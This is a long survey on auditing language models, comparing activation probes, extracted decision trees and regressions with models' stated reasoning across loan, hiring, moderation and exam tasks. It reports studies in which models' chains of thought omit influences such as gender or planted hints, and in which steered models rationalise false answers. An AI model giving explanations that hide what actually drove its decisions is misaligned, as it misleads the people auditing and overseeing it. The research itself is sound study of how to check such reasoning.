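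For each model and task, they plotted the share of answers that changed. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, summarises the result as over half of cases. That share means little by itself, because a model so damaged that it can only guess would also change about half of its answers. With equally large shifts in random directions, the share levelled off near 50%. The better evidence is that shifts along the probe's direction changed more answers than random shifts did for every model and task, especially in the two largest models.

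Steering also changed what the models wrote. One model defended its new answer about Lionel Messi by saying he is a basketball player. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. A language model sorted the steered answers into types, and Cox and colleagues checked 200 of them. In 24%, false premises supported the new answer. In 20%, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them, so a reader would have predicted the opposite answer. In 54%, the premises were false and the answer still didn't follow. This last type became more common with stronger steering, which suggests that much of it was damage caused by the steering.

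The researchers steered every token the model wrote, including the answer. Some of the changes may therefore come from pushing the model towards the word "yes" at the end rather than from altering a decision it had made before reasoning.

### A decision that formed late

Mendi and Bent (2026) found the opposite pattern in a different task in *Why2Speak*. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak up, for instance to correct a factual error, or stay silent. Mendi and Bent trained probes to predict the model's decision and compared them with a classifier given only the conversation's word frequencies.

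| What the predictor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the conversation only | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For at least the first three quarters of the reasoning, the activations predicted the decision hardly better than the words did. The same method found an early decision where one existed. When Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the model to decide without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the words. That was an easy case, though, because the fine-tuned model gave its decision in the next fragment of text.

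The content of the reasoning also affected the decisions. Replacing all of it with neutral filler changed 40.3% of them, while keeping the first half and cutting the rest changed 27.7%. The first half therefore made the model more likely to reach its eventual decision, even though the probe couldn't yet detect that decision.

The result may differ from Cox and colleagues' partly because Qwen3-8B could hardly do this task without reasoning. Before fine-tuning, it chose to speak in almost every case when it had to answer at once, so there may have been little for a probe to detect before the reasoning was written. The finding is also limited to 196 short, reconstructed conversations. In full-length ones, the activations did contain a modest early signal that the words lacked.

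### What the question gives away

Without the word-based classifier, an AUROC of 0.664 might have looked like evidence of an early decision. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority baseline and a classifier trained on the text of the prompt. The second requirement can be hard to meet. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes detected answers that flattered the user, but for Gemma 3 12B a word-based classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of their AUROC.

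Cox and colleagues report no such baseline. One of their anachronism questions describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the wartime bombardment of Iwo Jima. The right answer is obvious, and a model that usually answers correctly will probably give it. A probe that is nearly perfect on such questions may be detecting how obvious they are.

The same doubt applies to *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which used probes to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool such as a weather service. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set. But the prompt lists the available tools, and sometimes there are none, so the decision may often be predictable from the prompt's text alone.

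Their steering experiment is more convincing. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction of the change. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. When a user asked for a song and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it wrote reasoning that ended in setting the volume to 100. These results show that the direction affects the decision, but not that the model had decided before reasoning, because the researchers again kept steering while it wrote.

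Even if a probe beats a word-based classifier, the model may not have made a decision yet. The model computes its activations at the end of the prompt from the prompt alone, so they can't contain information that the prompt lacks, but they can make some of it easier to extract. A probe may succeed because the activations represent the question, even if they don't yet represent an answer. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, for example, a probe applied before the reasoning identified which of five kinds of problem a conversation contained with 51% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, although the decision itself was barely predictable.

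A stronger baseline would be a capable language model that reads the same prompt and predicts the target model's answer. The questions the target gets wrong would be especially informative, because a predictor that relied only on knowledge of the subject would choose the correct answer and so mispredict the target's.

### Reading back what the model has written

Probes placed later have another weakness, because the model's own text is now part of its input. The score of 0.976 at the end of the reasoning may partly reflect a conclusion the model had already written down. Mendi and Bent saw signs of this in 89 cases where the model's reasoning named the wrong kind of problem. Before the reasoning, a probe for the kind of problem agreed with the true kind in 35% of these cases and with the kind the model later stated in 26%. After the reasoning, it agreed with the true kind in 20% and with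 the stated kind in 40%.

A probe can also detect what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and trained probes on the activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but identified the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had chosen the candidate it was about to name.

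For Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, by contrast, probes could predict the final answer well before the reasoning mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, they predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so they weren't just recognising correct answers. However, those two figures cover positions throughout the reasoning, so the text already written may have helped the probes.

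### Large reasoning models

The models in these experiments are small, but Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two larger ones in *Reasoning Theater*: DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes on a single fragment did little better than chance, so they used attention probes, which are trained to combine the activations of many fragments. At each stage of the reasoning, they compared the probe's prediction with that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the text so far and used to identify the answer, if any, that the model had settled on.

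On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the final answer long before Gemini. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and Gemini both started near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate. The written reasoning therefore reflected the model's progress much better on hard questions than on easy ones.

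Gemini's instructions discouraged it from using its own knowledge. A reader free to use that knowledge could probably have predicted many of the answers from the questions, so Gemini's slow start on the easy questions doesn't show that only the activations contained the answer.

Early answers can also change. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in an older version. Its prediction changed when DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that the question concerned Python 3.

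Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only problems where reasoning clearly helped. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. Typically a single sentence made the model confident of its final answer, and the rest of the reasoning barely affected it. This point came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS 20B. On competition mathematics, altering a fifth of the numbers before this point left GPT-OSS's answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the altered numbers came later.

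Cox and colleagues' probes were considerably weaker on GPT-OSS 20B than on the other models for every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. So a probe at the end of the prompt seems least useful when a model has to work out its answer in writing, which is also when an analyst can learn most from that reasoning.

### A prediction without named cues

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, compared probing a model with reading its written reasoning. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's supposed answer, and tried to detect when a hint had changed the model's choice. For three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, a probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano reading all of the reasoning, and a probe applied afterwards did better.

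The comparison favoured the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5 nano is a small model without such training. The researchers also removed the cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint, which would have been the easiest for a reader. They could train a probe to detect the hint's influence only because they had planted the hint and knew how the model answered without it.

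An auditor usually doesn't know in advance which cue to look for, and an ordinary answer probe won't reveal it. When Cox and colleagues translated their probes' directions into the words the models associate with them, they found "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social behaviour, among many meaningless fragments. These words describe the verdict without giving the reasons for it. In the mortgage example, a probe might predict nearly every denial without showing whether the model was responding to the applicant's debts or to the neighbourhood's share of minority residents. A regression on the facts in the application gives each fact a weight, so it is more useful for an audit even if it predicts slightly less well.

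Probes are also harder to reuse and to obtain. Mendi and Bent's probes did little better than chance when trained on short conversations and applied to full ones. Fitting a probe requires access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders, whereas a regression needs only the inputs and the decisions.

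## Decision trees and scoring rules extracted from agents, judges and recruiters

The surrogates described so far mostly predict answers to separate questions. Some AI systems, such as those that steer a car or play a game, act in sequence, and each action changes the situation they face next. A system's *policy* is its mapping from situations to actions. Researchers were copying policies into decision trees several years before ChatGPT was released, and they now use related methods on language models that moderate text or score job candidates.

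### Why copied behaviour drifts

Suppose behavioural cloning produces a copy that is wrong in 1% of the situations the target meets, and a run lasts 100 steps. The copy's first error can put it in a situation that the record doesn't cover, where it is likely to make another. If it gets every step after the first error wrong, it will average 37 errors per run, compared with one if its errors didn't affect later steps.

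Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a copy with an error rate of ε can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps, instead of Tε. In a kart-racing video game with a track floating in space, they trained a linear formula to copy a human player's steering. Recording more of the player's laps didn't make the copy fall off less often, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, they copied a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often got stuck right against an obstacle, and its training data had no examples of the program escaping from that position.

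Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Record the target's actions and train a copy on them.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the target what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the copy on all of it, and return to step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) compares the third step to an expert reviewing each of a learner's actions and correcting the wrong ones. In the kart race, each round added one lap of data, and after 15 rounds the copy no longer fell off the track.

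Drift matters when the analyst forecasts a whole course of action or runs the copy in place of the target. If the analyst sees the target's actual situation before predicting each action, a plain clone is enough, and its error rate will stay at 1%. DAgger also needs more than a log of past behaviour, because the analyst must be able to put the target in new situations and see what it does.

### Trees that play as well as the network

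Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used VIPER, a version of DAgger, to turn neural networks trained by trial and error into decision trees. VIPER gives more weight to situations where the choice of action matters more, as measured by the difference in expected future reward between the best action and the worst.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
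|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. The tree for the cart is a single test with two outcomes. For Atari Pong, the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the screen image. Without VIPER's weighting, DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play Pong perfectly.

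These scores measure how well the tree performs the task, not how closely it matches the network's decisions. Bastani and colleagues prove that the two can differ widely, using an example that is essentially a corridor. The main prize is down a side passage near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize is at the right end. The policy being copied walks left and turns into the passage. A copy that always walks left agrees with the original everywhere except at the turning but wins nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but wins nearly as much as the original. VIPER is designed to favor the second copy, so a tree that plays perfectly may still predict the network's moves poorly.

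Bastani and colleagues used trees because a computer can prove properties of them. When they checked the simplified Pong tree with an automatic solver, they found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They fixed this by adding one test to the tree. The original network did not fail in that situation, so the two behaved differently even though the tree had a perfect average score.

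Large trees are also hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can look up the tests behind any single action of a VIPER tree but can't work through a deep tree unaided.

### Putting a tree into words

A language model can make such a tree easier to use. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used DAgger to train trees to imitate agents, extracted the sequence of tests that led to an action, and had a language model explain the action from those tests. Their main setting was a simulated rescue mission in which a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble. Some engineers cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first.

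In some situations, both kinds of engineer would make the same move. Zhang and colleagues took 20 such cases from agents that explored first. GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of them when given the tree's tests, but in none when given a sample of the agent's past actions or no record of its behaviour. Without the tests, it attributed the moves to the more obvious strategy of clearing rubble. The surrogate was most useful here because the agents' behaviour was not what common sense would suggest.

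The decision-tree tests behind one action don't always help to predict the next. When a rubble-clearing agent was about to reach its immediate goal, GPT-4 predicted the agent's next move correctly in 40% of cases with the tree-based explanation, and in 65% with an explanation that used no record of behaviour. The tests covered the goal the agent was about to complete, but not what it would do afterwards.

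In a study with 29 people, the odds of correctly predicting an agent's next move were about four times as high with tree-based explanations as without them. The odds with these explanations were also 18 times as high as with a mechanical list of the tree's tests, so the wording made a large difference. Participants couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false statements.

The agents were simple programs that gave no reasons for their decisions. A second model generated the explanations from the surrogate, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these may not describe how the agents really decide.

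*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds trees for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to accelerate. An ordinary tree tests one measurement at a time and gives a fixed answer at the end of each branch, so it needs many small steps to approximate a slope. ORCAID's trees can test weighted sums of several measurements, and each branch ends in a linear formula. The method then merges similar branches and repeats the process in a DAgger loop.

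One of their examples is a car that must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. With the car's position x and velocity v rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ORCAID reduced the neural network's policy to two rules:

- acceleration = 0.8x + 0.4, if at least one of three conditions on position and velocity holds
- acceleration = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, otherwise

The first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the conditions determine the direction of the car's push, and the formulas its strength. These two rules performed as well as the network.

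Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks, with up to 17 measurements and six simultaneous actions. It generally performed at least as well as ordinary trees and two older rule-learning programs, usually with a smaller model. The surrogate whose actions were closest to the network's did not always perform best, because small errors could add up over a run. To assess readability, they counted the numbers in each model and asked six language models for ratings, but did not test whether people could use the rules to predict anything.

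These networks, like the rescue agents, produce no explanations of their decisions. The studies therefore show how well trees and rules can copy a policy, but not whether they predict its decisions better than the model's stated reasons would.

### Rules for a model that judges text

Drift doesn't affect a model that moderates text, because its verdict on one message doesn't change the next message. But a message, unlike a loan application, has no ready-made list of cues. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find them. They studied Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two models that label requests to a chatbot as harmful or harmless.

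One of their examples is the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which a judge had wrongly labelled harmful. Their first program, CLoVE, explains one verdict at a time:

1. A separate language model suggests concepts that would support each verdict, such as "distressing imagery" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. A statistical method called LIME estimates which words affected the judge's verdict. Here they were "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
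3. Another language model discards any concept that these words don't support.

In the resulting explanation, the judge found the question harmful *because* it involves cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context and genuine inquiry. A second program, GloVE, groups similar concepts from many such explanations, labels each group, and checks that the label covers the group's concepts. This produces a list of general rules for predicting verdicts on other messages.

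The table shows how often these rules matched each judge's verdicts on seven sets of test requests. GELPE is an earlier method that builds a decision tree from individual words.

| Test set | Granite, GloVE | Granite, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
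| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

GloVE did much better than GELPE for Granite, averaging 85% against 52%. For LlamaGuard, GELPE's word-based tree did slightly better, at 80% against 78%.

The highest figures are less impressive than they look, because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests. A rule that always predicts "harmful" would usually agree with any judge that recognises most of them. Gajcin and colleagues don't report this majority baseline, which is the agreement reached by always predicting the judge's most common verdict. For LlamaGuard on OpenAIMod and XSTest, it can be estimated from GELPE's other scores, which imply that a fixed answer would match at least 61% of the verdicts. GloVE matched only 57% and 60%. However, its rules identified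 many of the requests that LlamaGuard flagged, which a fixed answer of "harmless" would never do.

### Altered text

Gajcin and colleagues also altered 100 requests from each of five test sets. A language model surrounded them with unrelated text, made them longer or replaced words with synonyms, and a program added typing errors such as missing spaces. The researchers then measured how much less often the judges and the rules matched the correct labels.

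The rules were often steadier than the judge. When unrelated text surrounded the OpenAIMod requests, Granite's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. Gajcin and colleagues count this as robustness, which would be useful in a replacement for the judge but is a fault in a surrogate, because the rules failed to predict the judge's new mistakes.

The rules and the judge were almost equally accurate on the original requests, so after the change their accuracy differed by about 32 points. With only two possible verdicts, they must have disagreed on at least that share of the requests. If the 100 requests were typical of the test set, fidelity therefore fell from 83% to 68% or less. Typing errors usually had little effect on either the judges or the rules.

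The rules also helped people little. Eighteen of the researchers' colleagues saw either GloVE's rules or GELPE's and predicted a judge's verdicts on ten XSTest requests. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those who saw GELPE's were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study did not test people without rules.

None of this used the judges' own reasons. Judge models often give only a verdict, so Gajcin and colleagues had a separate model suggest the concepts.

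Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, do use a judge's own reasons, by treating them as data for a statistical model. The judge compares two items at a time, names the features on which they differ and says which item is stronger on each. After grouping the features, the researchers estimate a score for every item on every feature. The model assumes that the judge is more likely to mention a feature when the two items differ more on it:

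probability of mentioning a feature = σ(f(difference) + habit)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, f increases with the size of the difference in either direction, and "habit" is how readily the judge mentions that feature in general. Another term allows for a preference for the item that comes first.

They tested this on 200 artificial cover letters for a software job, in which they varied 16 relevant features, such as years of experience and knowledge of Python. The method recovered all 16, while a strong language model that read all the letters at once and listed the distinguishing features found 13. Arnaudo and colleagues also use the reasons to audit a judge's decisions, by giving each item an overall score and breaking that score down by feature. This combines a surrogate with stated reasoning instead of comparing the two. If the reasons don't mention a feature, the statistical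 model treats this as evidence that the items hardly differ on it. Like stated reasoning itself, the audit can therefore be wrong if the judge is influenced by things it doesn't mention.

### A regression on invented applicants

Researchers who write the inputs themselves can choose the cues. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, invented 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers by combining different values for skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on a freelancing website and other attributes. First names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. They paired every profile with each of 16 project descriptions, which gave 172,800 pairs, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the chance of hiring for each pair three times on a ten-point scale.

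They then fitted a linear regression to the average scores. Its weights show how each attribute changes the score of a reference candidate, a European man with a master's degree who suits the project in every respect.

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No past projects on the website | −1.2 |
| Very different skills | −0.7 |
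| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Similar but not identical skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arab man's name | +0.001 |

The weights for the two kinds of name were not statistically significant. A daily rate above or below the client's budget lowered the score.

The regression explained 90% of the variance in the scores. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the regression's typical error was about 0.4 points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can capture interactions between attributes, explained 93%. These figures come from the data used for fitting, but the regression has too few weights to overfit 172,800 scores by much. Little of the remaining variance is noise, because Gemini's three scores differed for only 2.5% of the pairs.

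The 90% figure also depends on how much the invented candidates varied. If real applicants were more alike and their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.8, a regression with the same typical error would explain about 74% of the variance.

The weights also may not apply to other ways of using the model. Skills and demographic attributes mattered more when Gemini compared candidates side by side than when it scored them individually.

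### Why the combinations matter

The regression supports conclusions about causes because every value of each attribute appeared equally often with every combination of the others. The profiles with women's names therefore had the same mix of other attributes as those with men's names, so any difference in average score must come from the names. Drawing the values at random, as in Baig and colleagues' hotel experiment, has the same effect if there are enough profiles.

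Historical records don't have this property. Suppose a model takes off 2 points for inexperience and ignores names, and that half the women in a company's records are inexperienced but only a quarter of the men. The women will score 0.5 points lower on average, although their names had no effect. A regression can correct for experience if the analyst has recorded it. But if the women's profiles also mention career breaks more often, and the analyst hasn't recorded the breaks, their effect may show up as an effect of the names. Even with complete records, the effects of two cues that nearly always occur together are hard to separate.

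The weights from invented profiles are averages, however, so they can hide effects that cancel out. Among candidates who suited the project perfectly, an Arab man's name lowered the score by 0.026 points. But inexperience lowered the scores of candidates with Arab men's names by 0.071 points less than it lowered those of European men. Hoffmann and colleagues found these differences by adding interactions between attributes to the regression. The differences are tiny compared with the effect of experience, but a surrogate with a single weight for each name would miss them.

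Gemini also gave a brief explanation with each score. Hoffmann and colleagues quote some of these explanations to interpret the weights but do not test whether they predict anything. In one, Gemini wrote that a rate below the client's offer may indicate limited experience. If Gemini penalized low rates for that reason, a low rate should lower the score less when the profile lists nine years of experience than when it lists one. The existing scores could be used to check this.

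### Protected attributes in old loan cases

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) applied policy capturing to historical cases instead of invented ones. They gave five language models applications from the German Credit dataset, a collection of 1,000 old consumer loans. Each application has 20 cues, including three that discrimination law now protects: age, foreign-worker status, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's "good risk" and "bad risk" ratings, and another to the historical ratings.

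The regressions predicted the language models' ratings much better than the historical ratings, with an AUROC on held-out cases of 0.91 to 0.94 for the models and 0.78 for the historical ratings. But some of the weights must be imprecise, because DeepSeek-v3.2 rated only 33 of the 600 applicants in a balanced set (5.5%) as good risks, which is few for estimating the effects of 20 cues.

Weller and Barkett measured reliance on a protected attribute by the size of its fitted weights relative to the full set of weights. Sex and marital status had a share of 0.16 in the historical ratings and 0.08 on average in the models. For foreign-worker status, the shares were 0.13 and 0.11.

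Weller and Barkett then described the historical weighting in the prompt and told the models which cues were strong indicators. The models gave more weight to ordinary financial cues. The share for the applicant's checking account, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The share for foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models and stayed the same in the fifth. In Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 0.15 to 0.03. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may have resisted weighting protected attributes, or may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy. Because the shares are relative, larger weights on other cues could also explain part of the fall.

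The fitted weights can't show how much each protected attribute influenced the models, because the 20 recorded cues are correlated in the historical cases. The models received only those cues, so no unrecorded fact about an applicant could have affected them. Changing an applicant's foreign-worker status and asking the model again would measure that attribute's influence directly.

This study briefly examined stated weights. The models labelled how important each cue was in each case, and Claude rated foreign-worker status "high" in 56.8% of cases. Weller and Barkett see this as a conflict with the fitted weights. It clearly conflicts with the cue's 0.03 share of Claude's weights after the instructions. But the cue's original share was 0.15, which was higher than its share in the historical ratings and close to the 0.17 for length of employment in those ratings, so "high" may have been a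 fair description. Weller and Barkett did not use the labels to predict the models' decisions, so the study does not show whether the stated weights would have predicted them worse than the fitted ones.

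## What a gap between surrogate and stated reasoning shows

Weller and Barkett saw a conflict between Claude's "high" labels for foreign-worker status and its fitted weights. Such conflicts can arise even when the model's account is accurate. Suppose a regression fitted to a model's loan decisions attributes one denial mainly to the size of the loan, while the model's stated reason is the applicant's debts. At least six things could explain the difference, and each requires a different check.

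| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The account omits a cue that mattered | Change only that cue and ask again | The decision changes more often than when the analyst repeats the original question |
| Two cues mattered almost equally | Compare the two largest contributions in the regression | Most mismatches occur where the contributions are close |
| The model answers inconsistently | Ask for the decision and the reason several times | One or both vary between repeats |
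| The question about reasons elicits a different process from the decision | Reword the question, and ask for decisions with and without reasons | The gap depends on the wording |
| The regression gives weight to a stand-in for the real cue | Fit it again to inputs in which the cues vary independently | The weight moves to another cue |
| The account is right but too vague to predict from | Ask a more specific question | The new answer predicts decisions that the old one didn't |

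Several of these can be true at once. For instance, a near-tie between two cues also tends to make answers inconsistent. In Freedman and Toni's study, near-ties accounted for many of the mismatches, but removing attributes from the prompt still showed that the regression was more often right about which attribute had the larger effect.

Stated reasoning can be vague or omit factors, and the two flaws are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought *sufficient* if it determines the answer, and *complete* if the prompt adds little information about the answer once the chain of thought is known. "I considered the applicant's overall finances" is too vague to be sufficient. "I deny anyone whose debts exceed 43% of income" is precise, but it is incomplete if the applicant's neighbourhood also affects the decision.

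### Influences that explanations leave out

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times whether an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems was more qualified to be a nurse. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. In one explanation, it cited the younger woman's energy as a strength, and in another, the older woman's experience.

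To measure such omissions, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as the people's genders or what they were doing, and write new versions with one concept removed or swapped. They asked the target model each version 50 times. A concept's causal effect is the amount by which changing it shifts the distribution of answers:

effect = sum over all answers of new share × log(new share / old share)

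This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the shares stay the same. For the nurse question it would be 0.70 × log(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.74), or 0.42. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, the researchers used a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts. They then calculated how often the explanations implied that each concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the causal effects.

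| Target model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from 30 questions, too few to rank the models. The 90% interval for GPT-4o on the social bias questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86.

The individual omissions are more informative. On the social bias questions, the two GPT models' explanations consistently mentioned people's behavior and omitted their identity, whether or not either had affected the answer. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, because the description was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. Mentioning wealth had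 evidently made it more cautious, which Matton and colleagues attribute to safety training.

One medical question was about a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival (alert and oriented) affected Claude's answers more than any other fact in the case, with an effect of 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. Claude almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and her refusal of treatment, which had an effect of 0.10.

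This check depends on the quality of the edits. One edit meant to swap two people's races also swapped their genders, and another deleted a patient's body mass index along with the vital signs. If two concepts overlap, removing one may change nothing because the other still conveys the same information. Karvonen and colleagues used language models to filter out experiments whose edits changed several things at once. Their automated investigations, which test 5 to 15 edits to explain one behaviour, cost about $1 to $2 each, so an auditor can afford to check many cases.

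A model that omits a cue from one explanation may still mention it in another. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in questions for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention it. They then sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts on about 90% of the questions. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an answer.

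Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. This distinction matters less for predicting a model's decisions. If a model had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each explanation, it would have about a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 explanations, but someone who read only one would usually not learn about the hint.

A hint can also affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there, for example by changing how the model frames the problem. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the reasoning from different points and comparing the answers to find where the hint has its effect.

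### Answer options and wording

People who reported their weights badly could often recognise their own policy, so part of a gap can come from how a question is asked. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in language models in *Mind the Gap*. They compared 24 models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity.

For the stated ranking, they asked models which value in each possible pair should generally take priority. For the revealed ranking, they gave models 3,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma had two possible actions, and certain values supported each action. Every choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. The researchers turned these wins and losses into a ranking with a rating system of the kind used in chess. They then varied whether models could answer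 "equal" or "it depends".

| Where models could give neutral answers | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Questions about values only | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Questions about values and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

A model that can't answer neutrally must pick a side even when it has no clear priority, and these arbitrary picks make its stated ranking less reliable. Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers and left them out of the rankings, which removed some of the arbitrary picks from the questions about values. In the dilemmas, many models answered neutrally so often that too few choices remained to produce a stable ranking.

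The correlation of 0.2 is therefore poor evidence that Llama misreports its values. But the correlation of 0.7 doesn't show that its stated ranking would predict its decisions well, because many dilemmas may depend on comparisons that it declined to settle. The researchers didn't use the stated rankings to predict individual choices, but they put each model's own ranking into its prompt and told it to follow the ranking strictly. This didn't reliably bring the revealed ranking closer to the stated one, and for the Claude models it pushed the two further apart.

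A model's neutral answer can be accurate but too vague to predict its decisions. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between general principles, and it stayed neutral 84% of the time on average. It did take sides in concrete cases, and although those choices don't contradict its neutral answers, nobody could have predicted them from those answers.

GPT-4.1 answered more definitely that people choosing a partner put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success. When the prompt told it that it was Peter, it chose a very attractive woman earning $70,000 over an average-looking one earning $90,000. As Kate, it made the opposite choice between two men, and justified this by compatibility and long-term stability without mentioning gender. Gu and colleagues count Kate's choice as a departure from the model's stated principle, but one woman's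 choice can't contradict a general answer about what people tend to do. The difference between Peter and Kate is better evidence that the explanation omitted an influence, because the two prompts differed only in the names and genders.

Asking a model for reasons can change its decision. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) tested how well models predict customers' behaviour, such as whether a shopper would redeem a coupon. In 12 of 13 comparisons, the predictions were more accurate when the model answered at once than when it first wrote a few sentences of reasoning. The difference reached 14.5 AUROC points (on a 100-point scale) for models trained on this kind of task, but was only 1.4 points for GPT-5.5. An analyst who fits a surrogate to immediate answers but takes the stated reasons from longer replies may therefore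 be comparing two different decisions.

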